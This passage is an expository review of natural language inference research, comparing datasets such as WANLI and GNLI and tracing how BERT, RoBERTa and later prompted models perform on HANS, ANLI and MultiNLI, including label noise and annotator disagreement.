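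GPT-3 was worst at imitating contradictions. The seeds were balanced across labels, but workers labelled only about 15% of the final pairs as contradictions. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-3 was trained on mostly coherent text, in which a sentence rarely contradicts the one before it.

### Training on WANLI

The scores below are for RoBERTa Large. The diagnostic set contains expert-written pairs covering many linguistic constructions. BIG-Bench here means four small entailment tests from a larger benchmark.

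| Training data | Pairs | HANS | ANLI | Diagnostic set | BIG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 393,000 | 78.1% | 32.4% | 68.5% | 64.7% |
| MultiNLI, random sample | 103,000 | 71.2% | 29.0% | 64.7% | 56.8% |
| MultiNLI, most ambiguous pairs | 103,000 | 74.9% | 32.7% | 65.0% | 68.8% |
| ANLI | 163,000 | 80.6% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 77.1% |
| MultiNLI and WANLI | 496,000 | 82.0% | 36.8% | 71.6% | 70.8% |
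| WANLI | 103,000 | 89.3% | 41.1% | 72.7% | 85.2% |

Training on WANLI gave higher scores than training on MultiNLI on all eight outside tests, including the four not shown here, with about a quarter as many pairs. The 11-point gain on HANS is far larger than the roughly one-point variation Zhou and colleagues found between RoBERTa runs. Training on WANLI also gave higher scores than training on ANLI on HANS, the diagnostic set and BIG-Bench. The BIG-Bench gain is less certain, because the paper also reports a score of 75.4% for a model trained on WANLI alone.

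Models trained on the ambiguous MultiNLI pairs scored much lower on HANS than models trained on WANLI, even though GPT-3 was imitating pairs of that kind when it generated WANLI's examples. Selecting difficult pairs therefore can't explain most of WANLI's advantage. Adding MultiNLI to the WANLI training data lowered the HANS score by seven points, presumably because MultiNLI has many pairs that support the overlap heuristic.

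But new labels may explain part of the gain. WANLI's workers passed a qualification test and followed far more detailed guidelines than MultiNLI's workers did. One rule was that "if X, then Y" doesn't entail X or Y, which covers HANS's example about whether an artist slept. Another was that a premise entails a question if it answers the question. QNLI, one of the eight tests, uses the same definition, and accuracy on it rose from 52.7% to 81.4%. The guidelines also drew on the design of the diagnostic set.

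RoBERTa might therefore have improved partly because WANLI's labels follow these tests' conventions more closely. Having the same workers relabel the ambiguous MultiNLI pairs would separate the effect of the labels from that of the generated sentences. Liu and colleagues did not test the parts of their procedure separately, because each test would have required another large dataset.

Training on WANLI instead of MultiNLI lowered accuracy on MultiNLI from about 90% to 80%. The drop could also reflect the new guidelines or WANLI's shortage of contradictions.

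### GNLI

WANLI still needed two people to read every pair. In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) used a language model to label the pairs as well as write them. They focused more on unfamiliar text than on difficult reasoning, because people now use NLI models to check reviews, social media posts and legal documents, none of which appear in MultiNLI.

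The researchers began with a PaLM 2 model and 18 sample texts from eight domains, such as news headlines and place reviews. The model proposed new domains and wrote texts for them, but it generated a few of them, including certain types of forum, more often than others. The researchers read roughly a thousand of its outputs and chose 38 domains by hand, among them recipes, song lyrics and research abstracts. They then had the model write short and long premises for each domain, averaging 21 and 60 words.

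A larger model, FLAN-PaLM with 540 billion parameters, wrote a hypothesis for each premise and then its label. Prompting alone hadn't produced good pairs, so the researchers first trained this model on MultiNLI by prompt-tuning, which keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts only a short series of vectors (100 here) placed before the input. They hoped this would teach the task without encouraging the model to memorise MultiNLI.

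The resulting dataset, GNLI (General NLI), has 684,929 pairs. In one pair, the premise is a traveller's remark that the first three days of a trip were fantastic. The hypothesis adds that the rest was horrible, and the model labelled the pair neutral.

### Results on factual consistency

Hosseini and colleagues tested GNLI on TRUE, a benchmark of 11 datasets for judging whether one text is factually consistent with another. Five use summaries, three use dialogue, two use factual claims and one uses paraphrases. An NLI model can take the source as the premise and the text being checked as the hypothesis, and its probability of entailment serves as a consistency score.

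The measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen consistent text scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Guessing gives 50. The table shows averages over the 11 datasets for three sizes of T5.

| Training data | T5 Small (60 million parameters) | T5 Large (770 million) | T5 XXL (11 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 63.5 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
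| ANLI | 51.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| WANLI | 65.2 | 79.7 | 83.7 |
| MultiNLI, ANLI and WANLI together | 65.3 | 82.2 | 85.7 |
| GNLI | 72.1 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

Training T5 Small on GNLI gave a score 6.9 points higher than training it on WANLI, the best single alternative. The paper's abstract rounds this to 7%. The advantage shrank to 3.3 points for T5 Large and 2.0 for T5 XXL. For T5 XXL, GNLI did no better than the three older datasets combined. T5 Small trained on ANLI was barely better than chance, so a small model may be unable to learn much from difficult pairs alone.

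Models trained on a GNLI sample the size of MultiNLI did about as well as models trained on all of GNLI, so GNLI's size doesn't explain its lead over MultiNLI. The comparison with WANLI is less even because GNLI has over six times as many training pairs. In most of Hosseini and colleagues' tests, models needed about 300,000 GNLI pairs to do well, roughly three times the size of WANLI.

GNLI's gain over MultiNLI may come partly from its longer premises, not only from its new domains. Half of GNLI's premises are paragraphs, whereas MultiNLI's are mostly single sentences, and many of the TRUE tests have long source texts. A version of GNLI with all 38 domains but only short premises would show how much the length matters.

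Purpose-made data worked better still. T5 XXL reached 88.1 with TrueTeacher, a synthetic dataset of news summaries that a language model had labelled for consistency.

T5 Large scored 90.6% on MultiNLI after training on GNLI, 90.8% after training on MultiNLI itself, and only 81.1% after training on WANLI. GNLI's generator learned its labels from MultiNLI, so it probably learned MultiNLI's labelling convention as well, whereas new workers labelled WANLI under new guidelines. On ANLI, WANLI was the better training set, at 48.0% against 45.7% for GNLI, but training on ANLI's own data gave 63.6%.

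### Cost and label quality

Generating text with GPT-3 for WANLI cost $678, less than a cent for each of the 118,724 pairs that workers reviewed. Each pair received two reviews at 12 cents each, which cost about $28,500. The total was about 27 cents for each pair in the final dataset, excluding platform fees and the researchers' time. That is slightly less than the 30 to 40 cents that Vania and colleagues paid workers to write each hypothesis, without any checking. It is probably well below the cost of adversarial writing, which was about twice as expensive as ordinary writing in an experiment by Wallace and colleagues.

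Most of the remaining cost is human labelling, which GNLI avoids by using a model's labels, though these are somewhat less accurate. Three of the GNLI researchers labelled 500 of its pairs, and at least two of them agreed on 490. The model's label matched the majority label on 80.4% of the 490 and on 89.5% of the 344 pairs where all three agreed. These figures imply that it matched on only about 59% of the other 146. Many of those pairs are borderline. In one, somebody promises to post a video of the solution once their phone has finished resetting, and the hypothesis is that they have already solved the problem.

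Two people reviewed each WANLI pair, with modest agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.60). Agreement was somewhat higher on ANLI's verified test pairs, but nobody checked most of its training pairs.

WANLI chooses at random between the two labels when its workers disagree, which also limits how well any model can score on its test set. Given the dataset's mix of labels, a kappa of 0.60 means the two workers disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs. On those pairs, a model would match the chosen label only half the time on average, so even a perfect model should score about 88%. Yet Hosseini and colleagues report 92.1% for T5 Large trained on WANLI and 96.8% after adding GNLI. Scores that high are hard to explain unless some test pairs were also in the training data, so they are poor evidence that GNLI helps on WANLI.

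### Clues in generated hypotheses

Language models given the same instructions as crowd workers can write hypotheses that contain stronger clues to the label than the workers' did. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* reports an experiment in which GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral received SNLI's instructions and each wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses scored 86% to 96% on the three resulting datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI.

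Much of this comes from repetition. GPT-4 used "swimming" about 16,300 times in its training hypotheses, and 92% of those uses were in contradictions. If few hypotheses contain the word twice, about a third of GPT-4's contradictions mention swimming. Mistral wrote "sitting on a bench" more than 10,000 times. A simple classifier that used only ten words scored over 60% on each generated dataset, but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI.

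The labels were mostly sound. When the researchers checked 300 pairs from each source, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. Checking labels would therefore not have revealed the problem. For example, "two women are swimming in a pool" does contradict a caption about two women hiking.

Some clues to the label came from the prompt. Its example of a neutral caption contained the words "someone" and "catch", and both became signs of a neutral hypothesis in Llama's data. Gururangan and colleagues had suspected that the same example influenced SNLI's human writers.

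The hypotheses in WANLI give weaker clues to the label than those in MultiNLI. With balanced labels and equal amounts of training data, a fastText model given only the hypotheses scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on MultiNLI. BERT would probably score higher on both, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 86% to 96% above. GPT-3's prompts contained a different group of pairs for each seed, which probably made its output more varied than a single fixed prompt would have.

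The filter must have helped too, but only against some clues. RoBERTa had been trained on MultiNLI, so it would tend to be consistently confident about pairs that MultiNLI's shortcuts could solve, and the filter would remove them. RoBERTa had not learned the patterns peculiar to GPT-3's writing, so the filter could not detect them. WANLI contains a new set of words that predict the label, and some of them, such as "second" and "was", have no obvious connection to it.

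WANLI's premises also contain clues to some labels. A model that saw only the premises scored 42.9%, slightly more than the hypothesis-only model. Premises alone can't predict labels in MultiNLI because each one appears with all three labels, but in WANLI, GPT-3 wrote a new premise for every pair. A hypothesis-only test therefore misses some of the clues in this kind of dataset.

GNLI's generator learned from MultiNLI and could have picked up its writers' habits. Hosseini and colleagues note that prompt-tuning reproduced MultiNLI's balance of labels, and it may also have reproduced some of MultiNLI's word cues. A smaller generator, T5 XL, clearly used shortcuts. Many of its entailed hypotheses just repeated part of the premise, and many of its contradictions just added a negation. The researchers rejected its output. They did not release GNLI, so nobody else can run a hypothesis-only test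 on it.

The more recent *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* finds phrases that predict a label in human-written hypotheses, such as "practicing for" and "going to" for neutral, and uses a language model to write counterfactual pairs in order to remove these clues. But "practicing" is also a strong sign of neutral in GPT-4's and Llama's versions of SNLI, so a model that writes replacement pairs could bring back the same clue unless someone checks the new text as carefully as the old.

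### Dependence on one generator

Like ANLI's later rounds, WANLI depends on RoBERTa, which chose the seed examples and filtered the generated ones, but its benefits as training data don't seem limited to RoBERTa. T5 Base had no part in making the dataset, and training it on WANLI instead of MultiNLI raised its accuracy from 76.4% to 86.3% on HANS and from 30.6% to 38.2% on ANLI. RoBERTa's gains were about the same size.

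The generator also influences what the data is about. The United States accounts for 46% of the places mentioned in WANLI and 26% of those in MultiNLI, although WANLI's seed examples came from MultiNLI.

Using several generators might not solve this, because their hypotheses contain similar clues to the label. In the SNLI experiment, hypothesis-only models trained on one language model's data did much better on the other language models' data than on SNLI. A hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, 16 points higher than on SNLI's own. GPT-4 apparently reproduced many of the human writers' patterns, and did so more consistently than they had.

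A language model may have an advantage on a test it generated. In *Explainable Semantic Text Relations*, Aperstein, Gottlib and colleagues (2025) built a test for a related task, deciding whether two passages contain the same information, one includes the other, or they only overlap. GPT-4.1 rewrote the passages, removed facts from them, and kept only those about which it could consistently answer the right questions. It was also one of the models tested.

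The filter excluded passages that confused GPT-4.1, whereas ANLI selected examples that fooled its models. Any misreading that GPT-4.1 makes consistently could also have passed the filter and entered the answer key. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reduced this risk by testing models that had not written any of their items.

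## What larger pretrained models changed on HANS and ANLI

Even without WANLI, RoBERTa Large scored 78.1% on HANS after training on MultiNLI, far above the 50% to 55% that McCoy and colleagues reported for their four models in 2019. Much of the improvement came from the better pretrained network, without any change to the training data.

### Fine-tuned models on HANS

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned four pretrained models on MultiNLI alone and tested them on HANS. Two were BERT Base, with 110 million parameters, and BERT Large, with 340 million. Google pretrained both on 16 gigabytes of text. The other two were RoBERTa models with the same designs, but Facebook pretrained them on about 160 gigabytes. Tu and colleagues also trained BERT Base from random weights, without pretraining.

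Their HANS scores are averages over five runs and aren't broken down by label. Half of the HANS pairs are entailed, so an overall score of *a*% means the model got at least 2*a* − 100% of the non-entailed pairs right. The last column gives that minimum.

| Model | Pretraining text | MultiNLI matched | HANS | HANS non-entailed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, random weights | None | 67.9% | 49.9% | 0% |
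| BERT Base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 25% |
| BERT Large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 43% |
| RoBERTa Base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 48% |
| RoBERTa Large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 54% |

The true figures are probably close to these minimums, because fine-tuned models get nearly all the entailed pairs right. Joshi and colleagues measured 56.2% accuracy on the non-entailed half for RoBERTa Large, and Rajaee and colleagues measured 48.2% for RoBERTa Base.

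Size and pretraining text both helped. Tripling BERT's size added 8.9 points, and switching from BERT Base to RoBERTa Base added 11.6. The gains were not additive, since RoBERTa Large beat RoBERTa Base by only 3.0 points. The improvement was also uneven, with RoBERTa Base scoring 88.5% on the lexical overlap pairs, 70.0% on the constituent pairs and 63.9% on the subsequence pairs. Always answering "entailment" would score 50% on each.

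### The few counterexamples in MultiNLI

Tu and colleagues asked whether pretraining alone lets a model handle HANS sentences or only helps it learn from the rare MultiNLI pairs that resemble them. They counted 727 non-entailed training pairs whose hypotheses use only words from the premise. About 85% of these contradict the lexical overlap heuristic but not the narrower ones, so only about 110 contradict the subsequence or constituent heuristics, on which the models improved least.

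To test whether pretrained models rely on rare counterexamples in the training data, Tu and colleagues ranked MultiNLI's non-entailed pairs by word overlap, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained the models. HANS accuracy fell for every model, and fell further as more pairs were removed. Removing the same number of random pairs made no difference. With 6.4% of the training data removed, most of the pretrained models scored near chance, no better than models without pretraining. RoBERTa Large did slightly better than the others. Tu and colleagues conclude that pretrained models learn well from rare counterexamples but don't extrapolate to unseen patterns.

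I think the first half of that conclusion is safer than the second. The removed 6.4% of MultiNLI is about 25,000 pairs, roughly 35 times the number with complete overlap, so most of the removed hypotheses must have contained at least one word that wasn't in the premise. Removing these pairs left fewer counterexamples to the shortcut, but it also made overlap a more reliable sign of entailment in the remaining data, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

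The same account explains why longer fine-tuning helps. BERT's overall MultiNLI accuracy levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS and on MultiNLI's own high-overlap, non-entailed development pairs rose until about the tenth. Stopping training when overall MultiNLI accuracy levels off is therefore too early for both.

Rare counterexamples in the training data are enough to teach a model a pattern only when the pattern is easy to learn. Tu and colleagues also tested models on paraphrases, using PAWS. Its question pairs share their words but often differ in meaning, as in "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" After fine-tuning on ordinary question pairs, RoBERTa Large scored 39.5% on PAWS, hardly better than BERT Base's 36.1%. When trained directly on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set, every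 model quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 for HANS. A high HANS score may therefore be weak evidence that a model can handle longer sentences in which word order matters just as much.

### Learning to prefer linguistic features

Pretraining could help by teaching a network to recognise subjects, objects and clauses, or by making the network more likely to use what it already recognises. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) separated these two effects with 20 artificial classification tasks.

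In one task, every positive training sentence has its main verb in the "-ing" form and contains the word "the", while every negative sentence has neither. A model can fit the training data perfectly by learning either the grammatical rule or the rule about "the". On the test sentences, the two rules give opposite answers. Warstadt and colleagues score the result with the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the grammatical rule, which is 1 if the model always follows the grammatical rule and −1 if it always follows the rule about "the". When labels and answers are balanced, this equals twice the accuracy minus one, so a model that follows the grammatical rule on 80% of the sentences scores 0.6.

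Researchers pretrained 12 RoBERTa models from scratch, three on each of four amounts of text. They compared these models with the public RoBERTa Base, which Facebook had pretrained on an estimated 30 billion words. They then replaced a small share of the ambiguous training sentences with ones that fit only the grammatical rule.

| Words of pretraining text | Share of counterexamples at which the grammatical rule began to win |
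|---|---|
| 1 million | Never fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already under way at 0% |

Nearly all the models could learn the grammatical features when nothing else predicted the label, although those with the least pretraining did badly on two of the features. So most of the small models relied on the surface cue even though they could recognise the grammar, as McCoy and colleagues had suspected of BERT.

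Even the public RoBERTa followed the surface rule much of the time when given no counterexamples, though how often depended on the cue. It usually relied on grammar rather than the presence of "the". But the models in general relied heavily on whether a sentence was in title case, and little on sentence length.

MultiNLI's 727 counterexamples are about 0.19% of its training pairs, within the range where the billion-word models began to switch. This match is only suggestive, because most MultiNLI pairs are irrelevant to complete overlap and inference needs far more than one grammatical feature. Warstadt and colleagues expect such high-level features to take more data. Their models also differed in more than the amount of text. They considered smaller networks for the smaller datasets, and the public RoBERTa had also trained on news and web pages.

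### When a little fine-tuning does harm

If the preference for grammar comes from pretraining, fine-tuning on data that favours the shortcut might weaken it. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* tested this with RoBERTa Large, using fill-in-the-blank questions so that it could test the model before and after fine-tuning. Rajaee and colleagues later used the same format with BERT.

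| RoBERTa Large | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Fill-in-the-blank, no training | 51.1% | 62.6% |
| Fill-in-the-blank, 512 training pairs per label | 84.3% | 54.8% |
| Ordinary classifier, 512 training pairs per label | 81.4% | 52.6% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 33 points on MultiNLI and lowered it by eight on HANS. On the lexical overlap pairs, accuracy reached 100% for the entailed ones and fell below 10% for the non-entailed ones. The drop didn't depend on the number of passes through the data, so the researchers attribute it to the number of training examples and treat it as a kind of forgetting. Penalising large changes to the pretrained weights brought HANS accuracy back up to 60.2% but lowered MultiNLI accuracy by 1.6 points.

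The untrained RoBERTa's advantage is smaller than it looks. The 62.6% on HANS, which has two labels, is about 13 points above chance, while the 51.1% on MultiNLI, which has three, is about 18 points above. A model that can barely do the task also has little opportunity to overuse a shortcut.

These results seem to conflict with those of Tu and colleagues, whose RoBERTa Large reached 77.1% on HANS after training on all of MultiNLI. The number of counterexamples in the training data could explain the difference. At the rate Tu and colleagues reported, 1,536 training pairs would include about three with complete overlap and no entailment. That is enough data for a model to learn that shared words go with entailment, but too little for it to learn the exceptions. The full training set has hundreds of exceptions, and Tu and colleagues trained on it for 20 passes. HANS accuracy may therefore fall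 at first as the training set grows and recover later, although the two studies trained their models too differently to establish this.

### Prompted models from 2020 to 2022

Prompted models are used without fine-tuning, and their first results on ANLI were poor. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, every version smaller than the full 175 billion parameters scored about 33%, or chance, even with solved examples in the prompt. The full model showed what the paper calls "signs of life" on round 3. The table compares the full model's scores with others collected in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021).

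| Model | Solved examples in the prompt | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | None | – | 35.4% | 34.5% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 50 | – | 34.0% | 40.2% |
| LaMDA-PT, 137 billion | None | 39.6% | 39.9% | 39.3% |
| FLAN, 137 billion | None | 47.7% | 43.9% | 47.0% |
| FLAN, 137 billion | 6 | 44.2% | 41.6% | 42.8% |
| BERT, fine-tuned on ANLI | – | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |

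Comparing LaMDA-PT with FLAN gives the cleanest evidence on instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions. FLAN is LaMDA-PT after instruction tuning, and Google excluded NLI datasets from that tuning when testing on NLI. The gain of 4 to 8 points therefore can't come from learning how ANLI's workers wrote. On A3, FLAN also beat the BERT model trained on ANLI. FLAN's average score fell when the prompt included solved examples.

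Microsoft and NVIDIA's Megatron-Turing NLG was larger still, with 530 billion parameters, but scored only 39.6% on A2 with solved examples. On HANS, it scored 51.6% with no examples and 73.2% with several, while the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 stayed near chance no matter how many examples it saw. Some of Megatron-Turing's gain came from learning which words to answer with. With no examples, it gave only 70% of its probability to the two permitted words, "True" and "False", and two examples raised that to 100%.

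The developers also published the model's accuracy on each of the 30 constructions, with 32 examples in each prompt. Averaging these accuracies by heuristic and label gives the following results.

| Heuristic | Entailed | Non-entailed |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 64% | 98% |
| Subsequence | 84% | 61% |
| Constituent | 76% | 70% |
| All | 75% | 76% |

This reverses BERT's pattern on the lexical overlap pairs. The model got 95% of the non-entailed passives right, whereas none of the 100 BERT runs had scored above 4% on them. But it accepted only 46% of the entailed conjunctions, such as "The artist admired the professors and the manager" followed by "The artist admired the manager". Its two averages almost match those of McCoy and colleagues' crowd workers (75% and 77%), though people probably had little trouble with that example.

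These figures somewhat overstate the model's ability. The solved examples came from HANS's own training set, although never from the construction being tested, so the model had seen HANS-like pairs. The developers also shifted its predictions to offset its bias towards one label, and a user with a single new pair couldn't know how large a shift to apply.

### Six models on five benchmarks

By 2024, developers seldom reported NLI scores for new language models. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) asked whether NLI benchmarks were still useful. They tested six base models, which are pretrained but not instruction-tuned. Three were Meta's Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three came from Mistral.

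The five benchmarks were SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS, round 3 of ANLI and αNLI. In αNLI, a model receives two observations and picks the more plausible explanation of what happened between them. The researchers presented each item as a multiple-choice question and took the model's most probable letter as its answer.

With no solved examples, every model did poorly on every benchmark except αNLI. One example improved the scores sharply, but they mostly stopped improving after three or four. As with Megatron-Turing NLG, the quick improvement suggests that the models initially failed partly because of the answer format. The best scores reached 80% to 90% on some benchmarks. On ANLI, the larger models far outperformed fine-tuned BERT, but none exceeded 70%.

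Larger models did better within each family. Llama's three sizes were trained on the same amount of text, so the difference between them can't be due to the amount. Madaan and colleagues examined the effect of size more closely by pretraining two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on the same two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They tested each model at intervals during training, with four solved examples in the prompt.

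The 70-billion-parameter model began to improve on ANLI and αNLI after about 250 billion tokens and passed fine-tuned BERT after about 500 billion. The smaller model never rose above chance on HANS, MultiNLI or SNLI. Size therefore matters when the training text is the same. But the released Llama 3.1 8B did better than the smaller model, and Madaan and colleagues infer that a small model can acquire the ability with more pretraining.

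Accuracy also rose unevenly. The researchers used a rank correlation to measure how steadily it rose, where 1 means that accuracy never fell between checkpoints. The correlation was 0.77 on MultiNLI and 0.57 on HANS for the larger model, and 0.34 and 0.32 for the smaller one. Someone who compared two neighbouring checkpoints on HANS could easily conclude that training had made the model worse.

Madaan and colleagues also searched the pretraining text of their own two models for runs of eight tokens that matched test items. They found almost none for HANS. Many SNLI and MultiNLI items had matches, but these didn't raise the scores, probably because the premises come from public documents and the matching text didn't include the answers. Nearly every ANLI item had a match, which left too few clean items for a reliable comparison. The search covered only the researchers' own pretraining data,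 so the released models may still have seen test items with their labels.

### How far disagreement limits accuracy

A score of 90% may be close to the best possible if people disagree about the remaining pairs. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the MultiNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong and found every one open to interpretation. They compared the answers with ChaosNLI, a 2020 dataset in which 100 people labelled each pair.

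| Premise | Hypothesis | Entailment / neutral / contradiction votes | MultiNLI label | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit | Annexing Cuba is a great idea | 0 / 31 / 69 | Contradiction | Neutral |
| I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's | I thought I would like working on Liddy's campaign the best | 66 / 32 / 2 | Neutral | Entailment |
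| Sorry but that's how it is | This is how things are and there are no apologies about it | 48 / 12 / 40 | Contradiction | Contradiction |

Llama's answer was marked wrong on the Liddy pair, where most people gave the same answer, and correct on the last pair, where only a minority did.

Labels from a few people are bound to produce such cases. Suppose that 69% of people would call the Cuba pair a contradiction and 31% would call it neutral. If five of them vote at random, the probability that at least three choose contradiction is

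10(0.69)³(0.31)² + 5(0.69)⁴(0.31) + (0.69)⁵ ≈ 0.82

A model that always gave the majority view would therefore be marked wrong on about 18% of pairs like this one.

When Madaan and colleagues replaced the original labels with the majority label from the 100 annotations, 32% of the labels changed in MultiNLI, 25% in SNLI and 11% in αNLI. On the MultiNLI pairs, Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy rose from 64.0% to 69.7%, and the 70B model's rose from 57.7% to 67.5%. On SNLI, the 405B model gained 2.7 points, but the 70B model lost 1.9. The small Llama and Mistral models gained little on any of the three datasets.

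Those figures don't represent MultiNLI as a whole, because ChaosNLI includes only SNLI and MultiNLI pairs on which the original annotators were divided. It covers about 1,500 MultiNLI pairs, roughly 15% of the matched development set. If a third of their labels differ from the majority opinion and the rest of the set is sound, about 5% of all pairs are mislabeled. A model that always predicted the majority label would then score about 95%. Fine-tuned RoBERTa reached about 91% in 2019, so at most a few points of real improvement remain.

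Annotator disagreement doesn't explain the scores on ANLI so easily. Nie and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.68 for A3's test pairs, which means that two annotators chose the same label about 79% of the time. A person should match the gold label at least that often, since it reflects several votes. The best of the six models didn't pass 70%, which is below that level. True agreement may be a little lower than 79%, however, because people had approved these pairs before anyone measured agreement on them. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis prompted in 2026, still scored 61.6%.

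Accuracy against one label may also be the wrong goal when a third of readers prefer another. Madaan and colleagues therefore compared the whole spread of human votes, *P*, with the model's probabilities for the three labels, *Q*. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The result is 0 for identical distributions and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 for distributions that share no label. Error and overconfidence both increase it. For the Cuba pair, a model certain of contradiction gets 0.18, one certain of neutral gets 0.48, and one that gives contradiction 60% and neutral 40% gets less than 0.01.

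All six models were closer to the human votes than chance or fine-tuned BERT was, but still much further away than two groups of people are from each other. The distance shrank with model size and during pretraining, whereas earlier work on ChaosNLI had found no such benefit from better models. Accuracy on easy pairs also improved with size, which alone reduces the average distance, so it is too early to conclude that large models can predict where people disagree.

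### Facts that a model remembers

McKenna and colleagues found in 2023 that large language models tend to answer "entailment" when they remember the hypothesis as true, whether or not the premise supports it. BERT, which was trained on much less text, would seldom have made this mistake. In a hypothetical example, a premise about a tourist photographing the Eiffel Tower doesn't entail that the tower opened in 1889, but a model that knows the date may answer "entailment" anyway.

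HANS can't detect whether a model is relying on facts learned in pretraining instead of the premise, because no model could have learned whether "the doctor" paid "the actor". Such facts are more likely to affect results on ANLI, since many of its premises concern real people, films and places from Wikipedia. They could raise scores on pairs that rely on outside knowledge, like the one about the age of *Toolbox Murders*, and lower them when a hypothesis is true but doesn't follow from the premise. Replacing real names with invented ones would keep models from using these facts and leave most of the inference intact.

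### Several biases at once

*Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports HANS scores for three more recent prompted models. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning. The few-shot prompts contained three MultiNLI pairs and nothing from HANS.

| Model | MultiNLI, no examples | MultiNLI, three examples | HANS, no examples | HANS, three examples |
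|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 75.9% | 65.5% | 69.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.6% | 84.4% | 73.7% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 86.3% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 79.8% |

Qwen3 has several hundred times as many parameters as RoBERTa Large, but when prompted without examples it did no better on HANS than RoBERTa did after full fine-tuning. Min and colleagues had measured 82% for GPT-4o. HANS is still not trivial for large models that answer immediately. However, these scores combine entailed and non-entailed pairs, and a prompted model may lose points on the entailed ones, as Megatron-Turing NLG did, so they don't show how much of the shortfall comes from the overlap heuristic.

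Sun and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens when several weak cues point to the same wrong answer. They first checked which cues still influence GPT-5.1. For each of the four cues below, they drew 3,000 MultiNLI pairs with balanced labels, so an unbiased model should give each label about a third of the time.

| Pairs with this feature | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
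| High word overlap | 43.1% | 21.4% | 35.4% |
| Low word overlap | 31.6% | 37.2% | 31.2% |
| Hypothesis much shorter than the premise | 39.4% | 25.2% | 35.4% |
| A speculative word such as "might" | 39.5% | 25.8% | 34.7% |

The contrast between high and low overlap is good evidence that overlap still matters. The last two rows are less convincing because they are almost identical, as they would be if GPT-5.1 gave "neutral" too rarely across all of MultiNLI. Comparing each row with pairs that lack its feature would settle this, but the paper includes neither comparison.

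The researchers then built 6,000 test pairs from templates, each with five cues that favour entailment, and another 6,000 with three of those cues. In one pair, the premise is that Alex, "recognized as a constable", patrols the city every day to document its buildings and roads, and the hypothesis is "He probably patrols the entire city to document notable architectural features." The correct answer is supposed to be neutral, because the premise doesn't give Alex's gender.

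| Model | Three cues, direct answer | Three cues, with reasoning | Five cues, direct answer | Five cues, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 59.1% | 71.4% | 53.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 81.7% | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 87.9% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% | 82.3% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

Sun and colleagues interpret the low scores on the right as a sign that simple biases reinforce one another. But in the five-cue set, every neutral pair depends on whether "He" refers to the person in the premise. Most readers would assume that it does, which makes all these pairs entailments. A model that read them this way would score at most 66.7%, however well it reasoned. Every score in the last two columns is below that figure. The disagreement in SICK over whether there was one child or two was of the same kind.

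The convention can't explain all the errors, because the models also made many more errors on contradictions than on entailments. Some of the contradiction labels are debatable too, since their hypotheses contain words like "perhaps". But uncertainty about who "He" refers to explains errors on contradictions less well, and those errors fit Sun and colleagues' explanation. Among Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the larger ones leaned slightly less towards entailment, so size seems to help a little.

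The researchers advise against relying on step-by-step reasoning because it takes a lot of computation for a small gain. That fits the five-cue results, where reasoning added at most 2.3 points, but it understates the benefit in the three-cue results, where GPT-5.1 gained 17 points. Qwen3's 12-point gain is less certain, because the paper elsewhere gives its direct score as 68.6%. Reasoning can help a model detect that a tempting answer doesn't follow, but it helps much less if the model already treats Alex as "He", as most people would.

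## How much accuracy survives when words are removed

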